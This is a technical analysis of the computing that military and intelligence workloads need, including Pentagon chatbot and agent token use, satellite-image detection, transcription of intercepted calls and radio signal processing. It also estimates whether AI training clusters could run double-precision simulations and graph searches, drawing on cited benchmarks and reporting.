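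More users would have a larger effect, though how large depends on what they do. Stanley's statement sets a goal of more than three million users. If three million users averaged 400,000 tokens a day each, as Maven's users did at the peak, demand would be 60 times the peak.

Data from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot portal, suggest much lighter use. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026). But CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gives 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts in a little over five months, or about 44 prompts per person in all. At that rate, three million people would send around 800,000 prompts a day. Even at 10,000 tokens per prompt, the total would be less than half of Maven's peak.

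Agents that work for hours without supervision could raise demand much further, and Meta offers a civilian example. The Decoder reports that more than 85,000 Meta employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 23.5 million per employee per day, nearly 60 times the Maven figure. Some of this was waste, because an internal leaderboard ranked employees by consumption and some left agents running to improve their position. Even so, a workforce smaller than Maven's current user base can use 100 times as many tokens in a day as the Pentagon did on its busiest day.

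The table uses these rates for the Pentagon. The lower GPU figure is based on DeepSeek's average rate, and the higher one excludes stored input and applies the factor of 30.

| Scenario | Multiple of the Iran peak | GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three million users at Maven's peak rate | 60 | 2,800–150,000 |
| 100,000 Maven users at Meta's rate | 120 | 5,500–300,000 |
| Three million users at Meta's rate | 3,500 | 165,000–8.9 million |

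The lower figures are probably more accurate for agents. An agent resends much of the same text to the model at every step, so the operator can reuse a lot of stored input. The higher rate would also imply that Meta's employees alone occupied about 250,000 GPUs, which is hard to believe.

Only the last scenario exceeds a thousandfold, and the Pentagon was far from it in 2026. Stanley's statement gave a figure of over 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil in May, CDAO (2026), his office's own website, gave "hundreds of thousands" in June, and Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported more than 100,000 custom agents in July. These counts don't agree, and none shows how many agents were running or for how long. In September an official told Vincent that other programs couldn't call GenAI.mil's models and that users couldn't build agents there, at least with that official's access. Maven had gone further.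 Its agentic workflows used 894 million tokens a day, but about two GPUs could have handled that load at DeepSeek's rate.

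## Processing imagery, intercepted speech and radio signals

Maven's sources in the Iran war included radar signals and electronic communications as well as images, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Other programs must turn such recordings into text or objects on a map before an officer or a language model can use them. Measured speeds for similar programs allow a rough estimate of the computing required.

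### Satellite images and drone video

An image goes through up to five steps on its way to an analyst. Software first corrects it for the lens, the viewing angle and the terrain, so that each pixel matches a point on the ground. It then cuts the image into tiles, because a detector (the neural network that finds and labels objects) takes small pictures of a fixed size. The detector draws a box around each vehicle or building it recognises. With video, a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so a truck that appears in ten frames is counted once. Finally, the detections go to a person. Maven shows them as yellow boxes over the live feed, and analysts confirm or reject the labels.

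Detection suits a training cluster because the detector is a neural network and each image tile can be processed separately. It also takes few chips. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. At half-metre resolution, a tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels covers a square 512 metres on a side, so it takes about 570 million tiles to cover the land. One GPU processing 500 tiles a second would search them all in about 13 days.

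The real speed may be higher. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that one of its GPUs ran RetinaNet, a widely used detector, on 1,875 images a second in an industry speed test. *AI Inference*, a copy of Nvidia's detailed results, gives the image size as 800 by 800 pixels and the chip as an H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. Adjusted for pixel count, that is about 1,140 tiles a second, which would cover the Earth's land in just under 6 GPU-days. Operators overlap the tiles so the detector doesn't miss objects at the edges, and an overlap of 100 pixels raises the total to about 7 GPU-days.

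That test was a favourable one, with everyday photographs and highly tuned software. RetinaNet is also old. MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs the test, has replaced it with a newer detector in its tests for small devices. Three other measurements come closer to military work:

- The software company Ultralytics timed detectors made for aerial images on 1,024-pixel tiles. They took between 2.8 and 30.5 milliseconds per tile on a T4, a low-power GPU from 2018.

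- *CGEarthEye* (2025) tested much larger models, trained on images from a Chinese satellite constellation, on a graphics card for gamers. They searched 5,600 to 23,400 square kilometres an hour at a resolution of 0.75 metres. Half-metre images have 2.25 times as many pixels.

- *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) describes an actual worldwide search. Two models looked for solar panels and wind turbines and used 658 hours of GPU time on V100s, a 2017 chip. The images had a resolution of about five metres, so half-metre images would have up to 100 times as many pixels.

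| Detector and chip | GPU-days for the Earth's land at half a metre |
| --- | --- |
| Assumed speed of 500 tiles a second | 13 |
| RetinaNet, H200 | 6 |
| Ultralytics' aerial detectors, T4 | 18–200 |
| *CGEarthEye*, gaming card | 600–2,500 |
| *Global Renewables Watch*, V100, scaled up | up to 2,700 |

Even at the highest figure, the processing would take Colossus 1's 220,000 chips only 18 minutes. CSIS quotes an executive at the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one human analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images.

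Storage would limit the search's speed before the chips did. At three bytes per pixel, imagery of the whole land surface comes to about 1.8 petabytes. An H200 running RetinaNet at the tested speed would process 3.6 gigabytes a second, so a storage system as fast as DeepSeek's could feed about 2,000 of them, and the rest of the cluster would sit idle. Teams that search the whole world already plan around this limit. *Global Renewables Watch* used machines in the same data centers as the images. *TEMPO* (2025), which mapped buildings worldwide, divided 916,400 blocks of imagery among 130 V100s and streamed each block from the same company's cloud storage. The output alone came to about 43 terabytes per quarter.

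An ordinary high-definition live video feed at 30 frames a second has about as many pixels each second as 97 of RetinaNet's test images, so one H200 could search 19 feeds without skipping a frame. Ten thousand feeds would need about 520 GPUs, a small part of a large training cluster. Maven's image recognition during the Iran war probably fit into a small part of one cluster too, though detectors that need much more computation could require many times as many GPUs.

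Delay is a more serious problem. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale*, flew a drone with a 122-megapixel camera that took a picture every two seconds. They cut each picture into 432 overlapping tiles, about 91% of which were empty, and timed 20 detectors. The fastest needed 1.5 seconds per picture, but loading the file, cutting it up and merging the results took another 3.4 seconds. With tracking included, results arrived 5 to 35 seconds after the picture.

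Adding machines doesn't shorten that delay. An operator can keep up with the camera by giving each new picture to a different machine, which takes 3 machines for the fastest combination of detector and tracker and about 18 for the slowest. But each result is just as late, and by then the cars have moved. Zhu and colleagues scored the combinations twice, first as if results were instant and then with the delay included. The most accurate one fell from 54.5 points out of 100 to 21.9. A combination with a smaller, faster detector fell only to 26.3 and came out ahead. A training cluster could process the video of a thousand such drones, but their operators would not learn much sooner where a car is now.

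Demand could rise if militaries replaced detectors with vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. Such a model might turn each tile into about 1,300 tokens. The Earth's land would then come to roughly 740 billion tokens, or about 3,100 GPU-days at DeepSeek's rate for text it hadn't already stored. These models aren't yet an obvious replacement. Zhu and colleagues tested twelve of them, and eleven did no better than chance at finding the same object in a later picture. The exception, GPT-5.5, was right 66% of the time. Models released since then may do better.

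### Intercepted speech

Intercepted calls go through similar steps. Software separates the calls, skips the silences, identifies the language and transcribes the speech. A language model can then translate or summarise the transcripts, and analysts search them.

Suppose an agency intercepts a million three-minute calls an hour. That makes 50,000 hours of audio every hour. If one GPU can transcribe 200 hours of audio in an hour, the agency needs 250 GPUs.

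Measured speeds range from about a tenth of that assumed speed to 250 times it. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of speech models on one A100, the predecessor to Nvidia's H100. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3, which covers 99 languages, transcribed 146 hours of short English clips per hour, but 69 hours of longer recordings. A Meta model that covers 1,676 languages transcribed 21 hours of audio per hour in five European languages. Nvidia's much smaller Parakeet model transcribed 3,330 hours of short clips per hour and 1,000 hours of long ones.

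Better software can make transcription much faster on the same chip. In *Accelerating Token-and-Duration Transducer ASR Inference*, Chatterjee, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) sped up Parakeet on an H100 from 3,511 hours of audio per hour to 50,058 by rewriting the software that runs it. At that rate, a single GPU could transcribe all one million calls. Red Hat generated 36,396 tokens a second running Whisper Large v3 on eight H200s. English speech comes to about three or four tokens a second, so each chip was transcribing more than 1,000 hours of audio per hour, many times the A100's speed with the same model.

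| Model and chip | Hours of audio per hour | GPUs for a million calls an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's 1,676-language model, A100 | 21 | 2,400 |
| Whisper Large v3, long recordings, A100 | 69 | 730 |
| Whisper Large v3, short clips, A100 | 146 | 340 |
| Assumed speed | 200 | 250 |
| Whisper Large v3, Red Hat's software, H200 | 1,100–1,500 | 33–44 |
| Parakeet, short clips, A100 | 3,330 | 15 |
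| Parakeet, rewritten software, H100 | 50,058 | 1 |

The language determines which rows apply. Parakeet covers 25 European languages, including Russian and Ukrainian, but not Arabic, Persian or Chinese. For a language with few training recordings, a reasonable guess is that one H100 can transcribe 200 hours of speech per hour. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) reports that a model adapted to Kalenjin transcribed 5.33 hours of speech in 92 seconds on one H100, or 208 hours per hour.

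The fastest result also came from easy conditions. Chatterjee and colleagues used clips averaging ten seconds and sorted them by length. If Parakeet slowed as much on three-minute calls as it did on Srivastav and colleagues' long recordings, the agency would need three or four GPUs instead of one. Most of the test recordings were audiobooks, meetings and speeches, and a mumbled call in a local dialect is much harder to transcribe correctly. An agency might accept a slower model that makes fewer mistakes.

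Reading the transcripts could take more computing than producing them. At about 1,000 tokens per call, a million calls an hour would produce 24 billion tokens a day, slightly more than the entire Pentagon's peak daily use during the Iran war. About 100 GPUs could process that many tokens at DeepSeek's rate. Transmitting the calls is easier. They amount to 50,000 simultaneous conversations, which need only 3.2 gigabits a second at the standard telephone rate of 64 kilobits a second each.

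### Unit 8200 and Microsoft's cloud

The figure of a million calls an hour comes from reporting on Unit 8200, the Israeli army's counterpart to the NSA. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian in August 2025, describes how the unit moved recordings of Palestinians' phone calls to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Israeli sources said the project aimed to store "a million calls an hour". Straight Arrow News' *‘A million calls an hour’* restated this goal as the capability to process that many calls, but neither article gives a measured rate.

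The amount of stored data suggests a rate below the goal of a million calls an hour. Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, which the reporters equated with about 200 million hours of audio. Lawfare, which covers security law, dates the start of the storage to 2022. Spread over three and a half years, 200 million hours would be about 130,000 three-minute calls an hour, an eighth of the goal. The true number could be lower, because other army units also stored data with Microsoft, or higher, if the unit deleted old calls or compressed them more than the reporters assumed. A million calls an hour is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as a typical load.

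The unit turned to a commercial cloud mainly for storage. Its own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but it wanted to keep the calls of millions of people. According to one of +972 Magazine's sources, moving the data to Microsoft cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. The unit told Microsoft it intended to transfer up to 70% of its data, including secret and top secret material.

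Microsoft said that it hadn't known of any surveillance of civilians, and the Israeli army denied that Microsoft had stored or processed its data. Seven weeks after the article appeared, however, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that an internal review had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including Israel's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft shut off those services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft stands by those findings and cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. An intelligence service that relies on a company's machines can therefore lose access to them within weeks, even during a war.

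### Radio and radar signals

A radio receiver measures the incoming wave millions or billions of times a second. The measurements, called samples, mix together every transmitter within range. To separate the transmitters by frequency, software applies the Fourier transform. For N samples x₀ to x₍N−1₎, it calculates the strength of frequency number k as

Xₖ = Σ xₙ · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N−1.

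The program multiplies the samples by a pure wave of one frequency and adds up the products. If the signal contains that frequency, the products reinforce each other and the sum is large. Otherwise they mostly cancel out. Radar uses the same calculation to measure a target's speed, because the speed shifts the frequency of the echo. Synthetic aperture radar, which images the ground through cloud and at night, uses many such transforms to combine the echoes a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path.

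Calculating each frequency separately would take about a trillion multiplications for a million samples. The fast Fourier transform reuses intermediate results, so it needs only about 5N log₂N operations for N samples, or 105 million here.

An accelerator can do this arithmetic much faster than its memory can supply the numbers. Each sample is a pair of 32-bit numbers, or 8 bytes. A million samples don't fit into the small, fast memory next to each group of computing circuits, so the chip makes two passes. In each pass it reads all the samples from its main memory and writes them back, moving about 34 megabytes over the two passes. That works out to only about three operations per byte moved. An H100 moves 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it reaches about 10 trillion operations a second, roughly a sixth of the 67 trillion that its ordinary 32-bit circuits could do.

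A standard Fourier transform doesn't use the matrix units that make the chip so good at AI. *FlashFFTConv* (2023) puts the speed of these units at about 1,000 trillion operations a second. Programmers can rewrite the transform to use them, but this doesn't help when memory is the limit. *tcFFT* (2021) did so for 16-bit numbers, and on short transforms it ran at 96–98% of the speed of Nvidia's standard program, which was already close to the memory's theoretical peak. It was faster only when memory wasn't the limit. *TurboFFT* (2024) likewise reached 90% of peak memory bandwidth on two older GPUs, which leaves little to gain from better programming.

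Transforming each sample takes two reads and two writes of 8 bytes, or 32 bytes of memory traffic, so an H100 could transform about 105 billion samples a second. The limit is much lower if the samples come from outside the server, because a standard H100 server has one 400-gigabit-per-second network card for each GPU. Receivers usually send samples in a compact 4-byte form, and the card can deliver 12.5 billion of these a second. The GPU would then spend seven-eighths of its time waiting, and its ordinary circuits would run at about 2% of their peak.

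In principle, 12.5 billion samples a second are enough to monitor 12.5 gigahertz of radio spectrum, which includes most mobile phone, Wi-Fi and military radio traffic. One GPU could therefore transform nearly everything that a large antenna site receives, but the site would need a 400-gigabit-per-second link running at full capacity day and night. Ten such sites would partly occupy ten GPUs and need four terabits per second of network capacity.

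Some radio work makes better use of accelerators. Neural networks that recognise a type of transmitter from a picture of its frequencies over time are much like image detectors. Backprojection, a slower and more exact way to form a radar image, adds up the contribution of every radar pulse to every pixel. With 10,000 pulses and 100 million pixels, it performs a trillion additions, each with some further arithmetic, on less than a gigabyte of data. This keeps an accelerator's ordinary circuits busy, but not its matrix units.

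Faster algorithms for the Fourier transform would speed up this work only slightly on a GPU, which would still have to read and write every sample even if the arithmetic took no time. In late 2026, AI systems found algorithms that need fewer operations than the fast Fourier transform when the number of samples is very large. Such algorithms can have a large constant factor, so they may save nothing for a million samples. A practical version would help more on a small chip with fast memory and slow arithmetic.

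### The Condor cluster

The US Air Force used commercial hardware for this kind of analysis long before the AI boom. In 2010, its research laboratory in Rome, New York, built a supercomputer called Condor from Sony PlayStation 3 consoles. Graham's *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (2010) gives the total as 1,716 consoles, while Littell's *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (2010) lists 1,760 PlayStation processors and 168 GPUs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL Unveils Condor Cluster Supercomputer* lists sharpening synthetic aperture radar images among the planned uses. According to Government Technology's *PlayStation 3 Clusters Providing Low-Cost Supercomputing to Universities*, the laboratory also used Condor to analyse spy-plane imagery and search large amounts of text before opening it to universities.

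Condor cost $2 million and could do about 500 trillion operations a second. Comparable supercomputers cost at least $50 million, according to Condor's director, Mark Barnell. He told Graham that the laboratory had chosen the hardware to suit particular applications, and that larger supercomputers could run programs that Condor couldn't. Training clusters are also built for particular applications and can't run every program that other supercomputers can. Work like Condor's would need only a small part of a modern cluster, since eight H100s, the contents of one server, have a higher peak speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic than all of Condor.

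### What to process near the sensor

Raw radio samples are best processed near the antenna. Most of the spectrum is empty or uninteresting at any moment, so a small computer on site can run a Fourier transform, keep the frequencies that carry a signal and discard the rest. The site then sends a few megabits a second instead of hundreds of gigabits, and a distant cluster can transcribe conversations or compare the transmitters with a database.

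Work on wide-area video can be similarly divided between the drone and the data center. The camera that Zhu and colleagues used produces about 1.5 gigabits a second before compression, but the boxes around the 39 objects in an average picture take up roughly a kilobyte. A drone that detects objects on board can send the boxes over a weak radio link, along with image patches of anything unusual. It can also keep following a car when an enemy jams the link. Only slower analysis, such as tracing where a truck has been over the past month, needs a data center.

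Satellites have the same reasons to process images on board, but much less power available. *Optimizing Latent Representations for Robust Building Damage Assessment Onboard Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) assumes that a chip in orbit could search about 100 tiles a second, enough to cover an area the size of Paris in one or two seconds. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) suggests that this is optimistic for small satellites. On a ground copy of one satellite's computer, which drew 5 to 7 watts, a cloud-detection model took 5.4 seconds per tile and about nine minutes for a set of 88. That is more than 500 times slower than the assumed rate, though the programs and chips differ. For now, most satellite images will have to be sent to the ground in full, and a data center is a sensible place to search them.

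Recorded speech and image archives therefore suit a training cluster best. The chips fit the work, the software exists, the jobs can run independently, and a delay of a few seconds does no harm. But processing each day's recordings and images would occupy only a few hundred or a few thousand GPUs, too few to justify stopping a training run.

A whole cluster becomes useful when an agency wants to search years of stored material at once, for example after it learns of a new code word or gets a better model. Transcribing 200 million hours of recordings at Whisper's slower speed would take 2.9 million GPU-hours, or about 13 hours on 220,000 A100s. But copying the 11,500 terabytes of recordings to the site would take 11 days over a link of 100 gigabits a second. To use a training cluster this way in an emergency, an agency would need to have a copy of its archive there already.

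## Simulation and other work that depends on number precision and the network

Language models, image detectors and transcription programs can use low-precision numbers, and an operator can divide their work into pieces that exchange little data. Many simulations need high-precision numbers and constant communication between the pieces, so it is less certain that a training cluster can run them well.

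### What militaries simulate

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its weapons laboratories use simulation to judge whether the stockpile still works. Their software calculates how explosives compress metal and how radiation carries energy through it. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the government uses El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for this work. The armed forces and their contractors also simulate air flow around missiles, radar echoes from aircraft, the weather and whole military campaigns.

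A physical simulation usually divides space into millions of cells and time into short steps. A double-precision number holds about 16 decimal digits, and a single-precision (32-bit) number about seven. If a program adds 0.00000001 to 1 at each of a million steps in single precision, the result is still exactly 1 instead of 1.01. Language model training tolerates such rounding errors because they act like a little extra noise.

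| Simulation | Precision usually needed | Communication between chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Double | Heavy, at every step |
| Air flow | Mostly double | Neighbouring blocks, at every step |
| Radar scattering | Single or double, depending on shape and method | Heavy, in large blocks |
| Weather (physics-based) | Single for most of the model | Neighbouring blocks and sometimes all chips |
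| Campaign war games | Hardly matters | Little, because the runs are separate |

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) moved its daily forecasts to single precision in 2021, after tests showed no loss of accuracy. Other programs might tolerate the same change, but each one needs its own tests.

### Double precision on AI chips

Newer AI chips are not always better at double precision, and one is far worse. The table gives speeds in teraflops (trillions of operations per second), except for the last column, which is in exaflops (1 exaflop is a million teraflops).

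| Chip | 8-bit speed | Native FP64 speed | FP64 for 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 2,000 | 34 ordinary, 67 in matrix units | 3.4–6.7 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 37–40 | 3.7–4.0 |
| B300 | 5,000 | 1.2–1.4 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 33 | 3.3 |

The H100's FP64 figures come from *Nvidia and fp64?*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum. For the B300, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives 1.39 teraflops, the cloud company DataCrunch gives 1.25, and *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites 1.2 from Nvidia's datasheet. Nvidia rebalanced the B300's circuits towards 4-bit arithmetic for AI, which reduced its double-precision performance. By contrast, *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026) quotes 60.3 teraflops for the CPU in LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer with no accelerators.

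El Capitan's measured speed is 1.809 exaflops on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test that solves a very large set of linear equations in double precision. The theoretical speed of 100,000 H100s is up to 3.7 times that, but real machines fall short of their theoretical speed. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system with 14,400 H100s, reached 561.2 petaflops (0.56 exaflops) on HPL, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That is 39 teraflops per chip. If that speed held at larger scale, 100,000 H100s would be about twice as fast as El Capitan.

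A cluster of 100,000 B300s would reach about 7% of El Capitan's speed, but it would be 2.5 times the size of the H100 cluster in Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, which measure AI arithmetic. A government choosing a site for simulation therefore needs to know which chips are there, and an older site may well be better. SpaceXAI advertised Colossus 1 as suitable for scientific simulation. The arithmetic supports that claim if about 200,000 of its 220,000 chips are H100s and H200s, which have the same FP64 speed.

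Many simulations never reach a chip's peak speed, because memory limits them first. Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's supercomputing centre in Japan, works through a common case, a program that updates each cell from its own value and those of its six neighbours. The program does about half an operation per byte read. The B300 reads 8 trillion bytes a second, enough data for 4 teraflops of such work, but its FP64 circuits can do only 1.3. The B200 has about the same memory speed and enough FP64 capacity to keep up with it, so it would run this program about three times as fast as the newer B300.

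### Building long numbers from short ones

Programmers can get double precision out of a chip's low-precision circuits with the Ozaki scheme, a method that resembles long multiplication. A machine that can only multiply two-digit numbers can still multiply 1,234 by 5,678 if it splits them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The four small products are 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652. Shifted into the right places and added, they give the exact answer, 7,006,652. The Ozaki scheme splits whole matrices in a similar way, so the matrix units built for AI do nearly all the arithmetic.

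The amount of computation in this first version grows with the square of the number of slices, and *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) notes that memory use also rises with the number of slices. A second version uses remainders instead of slices. The remainders from dividing a whole number below 105 by 3, 5 and 7 are enough to identify it. The chip can therefore calculate a product's remainder for each of a dozen or so divisors and then reconstruct the product. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) explains that the amount of computation in this version grows only in proportion to the number of divisors, and that every entry of the result meets the same error bounds as ordinary double precision.

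The remainders are slightly too long to fit in one 8-bit floating-point number, so each divisor requires three multiplications. The whole calculation needs one more to estimate the size of the inputs, for a total of 37 with 12 divisors. Dividing the B300's 5,000 teraflops by 37 gives Matsuoka's ceiling of about 135 teraflops, roughly 100 times the native speed. The ceiling on Rubin is about 473 teraflops.

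Measured speeds are lower. Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura, who proposed the second version in 2025, measured 57 to 80 teraflops on Nvidia's GH200, which contains an H100-type GPU with a native peak of 67 teraflops. Nvidia lists about 200 teraflops for Rubin, or 42% of the ceiling. Matsuoka suspects that the chip spends too much time splitting numbers when the matrices are moderately sized. Testing many matrix sizes could settle this.

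The choice of chip matters here too. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) finds that for large matrices, the speed of the 8-bit integer units limits the common form of the scheme. Tom's Hardware's table shows that Nvidia cut the speed of those units from 4,500 trillion operations a second on the B200 to 319 trillion on the B300. Rubin's speed is even lower, so the B300 and Rubin both need the newer floating-point form.

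Supporters and sceptics agree that FP64 emulation works for multiplying large matrices, but disagree about how much of a real simulation consists of such multiplication. Nvidia's Dan Ernst defends emulation in TechBriefly (2026), saying "it's still FP64". Nvidia has added it to its standard mathematics library and describes it as a faster way to multiply FP64 matrices. AMD is instead building the MI430X, a chip with FP64 circuits. Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built* lists its native FP64 performance as up to 200 teraflops.

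Matsuoka makes the boldest claim, that 8-bit arithmetic can do most of the matrix work in science at double-precision accuracy. But his speeds for memory-limited programs come from a model, and he acknowledges exceptions. The largest is the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which on a B300 would take about five to seven times as long as memory access alone. Emulation would still be faster than the chip's native double-precision circuits. His centre also plans to use Nvidia's GPUs in its next flagship machine, so it needs emulation to succeed.

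Radar scattering is probably the best military candidate. One standard method divides an aircraft's surface into patches that all affect one another, which produces the large, full matrices that the scheme handles well. Air-flow programs spend much of their time on small or mostly empty matrices, where emulation is much less proven.

Some programs can avoid emulation by solving the equations approximately in low-precision numbers and then correcting the answer until it reaches double-precision accuracy. CHIE-4, a Japanese cluster of B200s, ran 24.4 times as fast on a test of this approach as on HPL, according to IT-Online. The approach works well for the test's equations, but the corrections can fail to converge for equations in which small changes in the input cause large changes in the answer.

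### Small messages that must arrive quickly

During training, chips exchange large and predictable messages. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights produces about 140 gigabytes of corrections per step. Which data goes where is set in advance, so the software can send the first part while the chips are still calculating the rest. For training, the network's most important property is how many bytes it moves per second.

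A simulation often depends more on latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives. Suppose engineers simulate air flow with a billion cells, five numbers per cell, on 64 GPUs. Each GPU holds a cube 256 cells on a side and sends each neighbour the values on one face, about 2.6 megabytes. That takes about 50 microseconds on a 400-gigabit link, and the calculation between exchanges takes far longer.

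On 32,768 GPUs, each cube is only 32 cells on a side. A face is now 41 kilobytes, which the link could carry in under a microsecond, but the message still takes a few microseconds to pass through the network cards and switches. Each GPU has 1/512 as much calculation to do in the meantime, so it spends much of its time waiting. Many programs also add up one number from every chip at every step, and no chip can continue until it receives the total. Past a few thousand GPUs, more hardware would hardly speed up this simulation.

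Engineers often need many simulations, though. To learn how a missile behaves at 1,000 combinations of speed and angle, they could run one simulation for each, using 64 GPUs apiece. The simulations don't communicate with each other, and together they would occupy 64,000 GPUs.

The network's layout determines how well the cluster handles a single large simulation:

- In a fat tree, switches form layers, and the upper layers have as much total capacity as the lower ones. Any chip can reach any other at full speed, which suits almost every simulation. Owners often save money on the top layer. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes a cluster of 24,000 GPUs with full capacity inside groups of 3,072 and a seventh of that between groups. A simulation that fits in one group would not notice.

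- A rail-optimised network connects the first GPU of every server to one switch, the second GPU of every server to another, and so on. Training mostly exchanges data between GPUs in the same position, so its messages cross few switches. A simulation's neighbouring blocks may sit in different positions. The message then has to hop to another GPU inside the server first, or climb to a higher layer of switches. Programmers can reduce the problem by placing the blocks carefully.

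- Google's TPUs form a torus, a three-dimensional grid in which each chip links directly to six neighbours and the edges wrap around. This matches a simulation that divides space into blocks. Distant chips are slow to reach, however: in a TPU v4 group of 4,096 chips, the farthest pair are 24 links apart. A larger obstacle is that TPUs have no double-precision circuits, and neither do Amazon's Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle.

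El Capitan uses a fourth design. The TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) list gives its manufacturer as HPE, whose Slingshot network connects groups of switches directly to one another. A message on the shortest route crosses at most four switches, compared with up to five in a three-layer fat tree. The extra switch adds well under a microsecond per message.

### Supercomputer tests on AI clusters

HPL is a poor measure of network and memory performance, because multiplying large matrices takes a lot of arithmetic per byte moved. A second test, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), solves equations in which each cell depends only on its neighbours. Tom's Hardware describes it as closer to real scientific code. El Capitan reaches 17.4 petaflops on it, about 1% of its HPL speed.

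The table uses the June 2026 results from TOP500 (2026). The list counts processor cores, so the chip numbers here come from dividing those counts by the number of cores in each server. This assumes that both tests used the whole listed machine.

| Machine | Chips | Network | HPL per chip (teraflops) | HPCG per chip (teraflops) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| El Capitan | 45,000 AMD MI300A | Slingshot | 40 | 0.39 |
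| Gefion | 1,528 H100 | InfiniBand, eight rails | 44 | 0.49 |
| SAKURAONE | 784 H100 | Ethernet | 43 | 0.51 |
| ABCI 3.0 | 3,328 H200 | InfiniBand | 44 | 0.73 |
| CHIE-4 | 4,088 B200 | InfiniBand | 33 | 0.92 |
| KDDI GPU Cloud | 792 GB200 | Ethernet | 28 | 0.67 |

On HPCG, all of these AI clusters score higher per chip than El Capitan. Memory speed explains most of the ranking. The H200 reads memory about 1.4 times as fast as the H100 and scores about 1.5 times as high. The two H100 clusters score almost the same despite having quite different networks, so neither a rail layout nor Ethernet seems to reduce performance much at this size.

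None of the AI clusters in the table has more than about 4,100 chips, and the network matters more as a machine grows. HiPerGator AI, with 504 B200s, gets 1.09 teraflops per chip on the HPCG benchmark. CHIE-4 has eight times as many chips and gets 16% less per chip. We don't know how much performance per chip a cluster of 100,000 would lose.

The B300 may do better on HPCG than its FP64 figure suggests. A B200 achieves only about one teraflop on the test, slightly less than the B300's native FP64 limit. Programs that do as little arithmetic per byte as HPCG might therefore run almost as fast on a B300 as on a B200, while those that do more would hit the B300's limit.

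Owners of the largest training clusters rarely enter these rankings. The November list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). In *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, 翁 (2026) reports the organisers' explanation that growth has shifted to "AI factories". 翁 also puts the combined HPL speed of all 500 machines at 19.57 exaflops, which about 500,000 H100s would match at Eagle's measured speed per chip.

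### Searching networks of people

Intelligence analysts often want to know who is connected to whom. Starting from one suspect's phone, a program finds everyone who called it, then everyone who called those people, and so on. Computer scientists call this breadth-first search, and the Graph500 list ranks machines by how many links they can follow per second.

Graph500 is a hard test for a network because each step sends huge numbers of tiny messages to unpredictable places. Its traffic lacks nearly everything that makes training traffic easy. Supercomputers built from CPUs long led the list, and by June 2025 Japan's Fugaku had won 11 times in a row. RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025) gives its speed as about 204 trillion links a second, and the Graph500 list shows that it used 152,064 servers.

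In November 2025, a commercial AI cluster in Dallas doubled that rate. NVIDIA used 8,192 H100s in about 1,000 servers owned by the cloud company CoreWeave to follow 410 trillion links a second. The network of links was artificial, with 2.2 trillion points and 35 trillion links. At that speed, one complete search took less than a tenth of a second.

This result also depended on new software, written by Nvidia's engineers, that lets GPUs send messages straight to the network card without involving the CPU and packs many small messages into larger ones. Nvidia concludes that fluid dynamics and weather programs could benefit in the same way. This is plausible but goes beyond the test, because a search has many messages to pack together at each step, while a simulation may be waiting for a single one.

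For intelligence work, Nvidia's record run shows that the chips and the network are easily good enough, but not that an agency needs so many chips. A country of 90 million people with 200 contacts each has 9 billion links, which would fit on three GPUs if packed as densely as in that run. Real records also include times, places and names, which take up more memory, and new calls arrive constantly. Even if this raised the requirement a hundredfold, an agency would need about 200 GPUs.

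### Moving defense software to GPUs

There is no public count of how much American defense simulation software runs on GPUs, but the laboratories' machines give an indication. El Capitan gets most of its speed from the GPU circuits in its AMD chips, and its predecessor, Sierra, used Nvidia V100s. Livermore's main weapons simulation programs have therefore run on both companies' chips. This is possible because programmers write each calculation once, using a software layer called RAJA, and then compile it for either kind.

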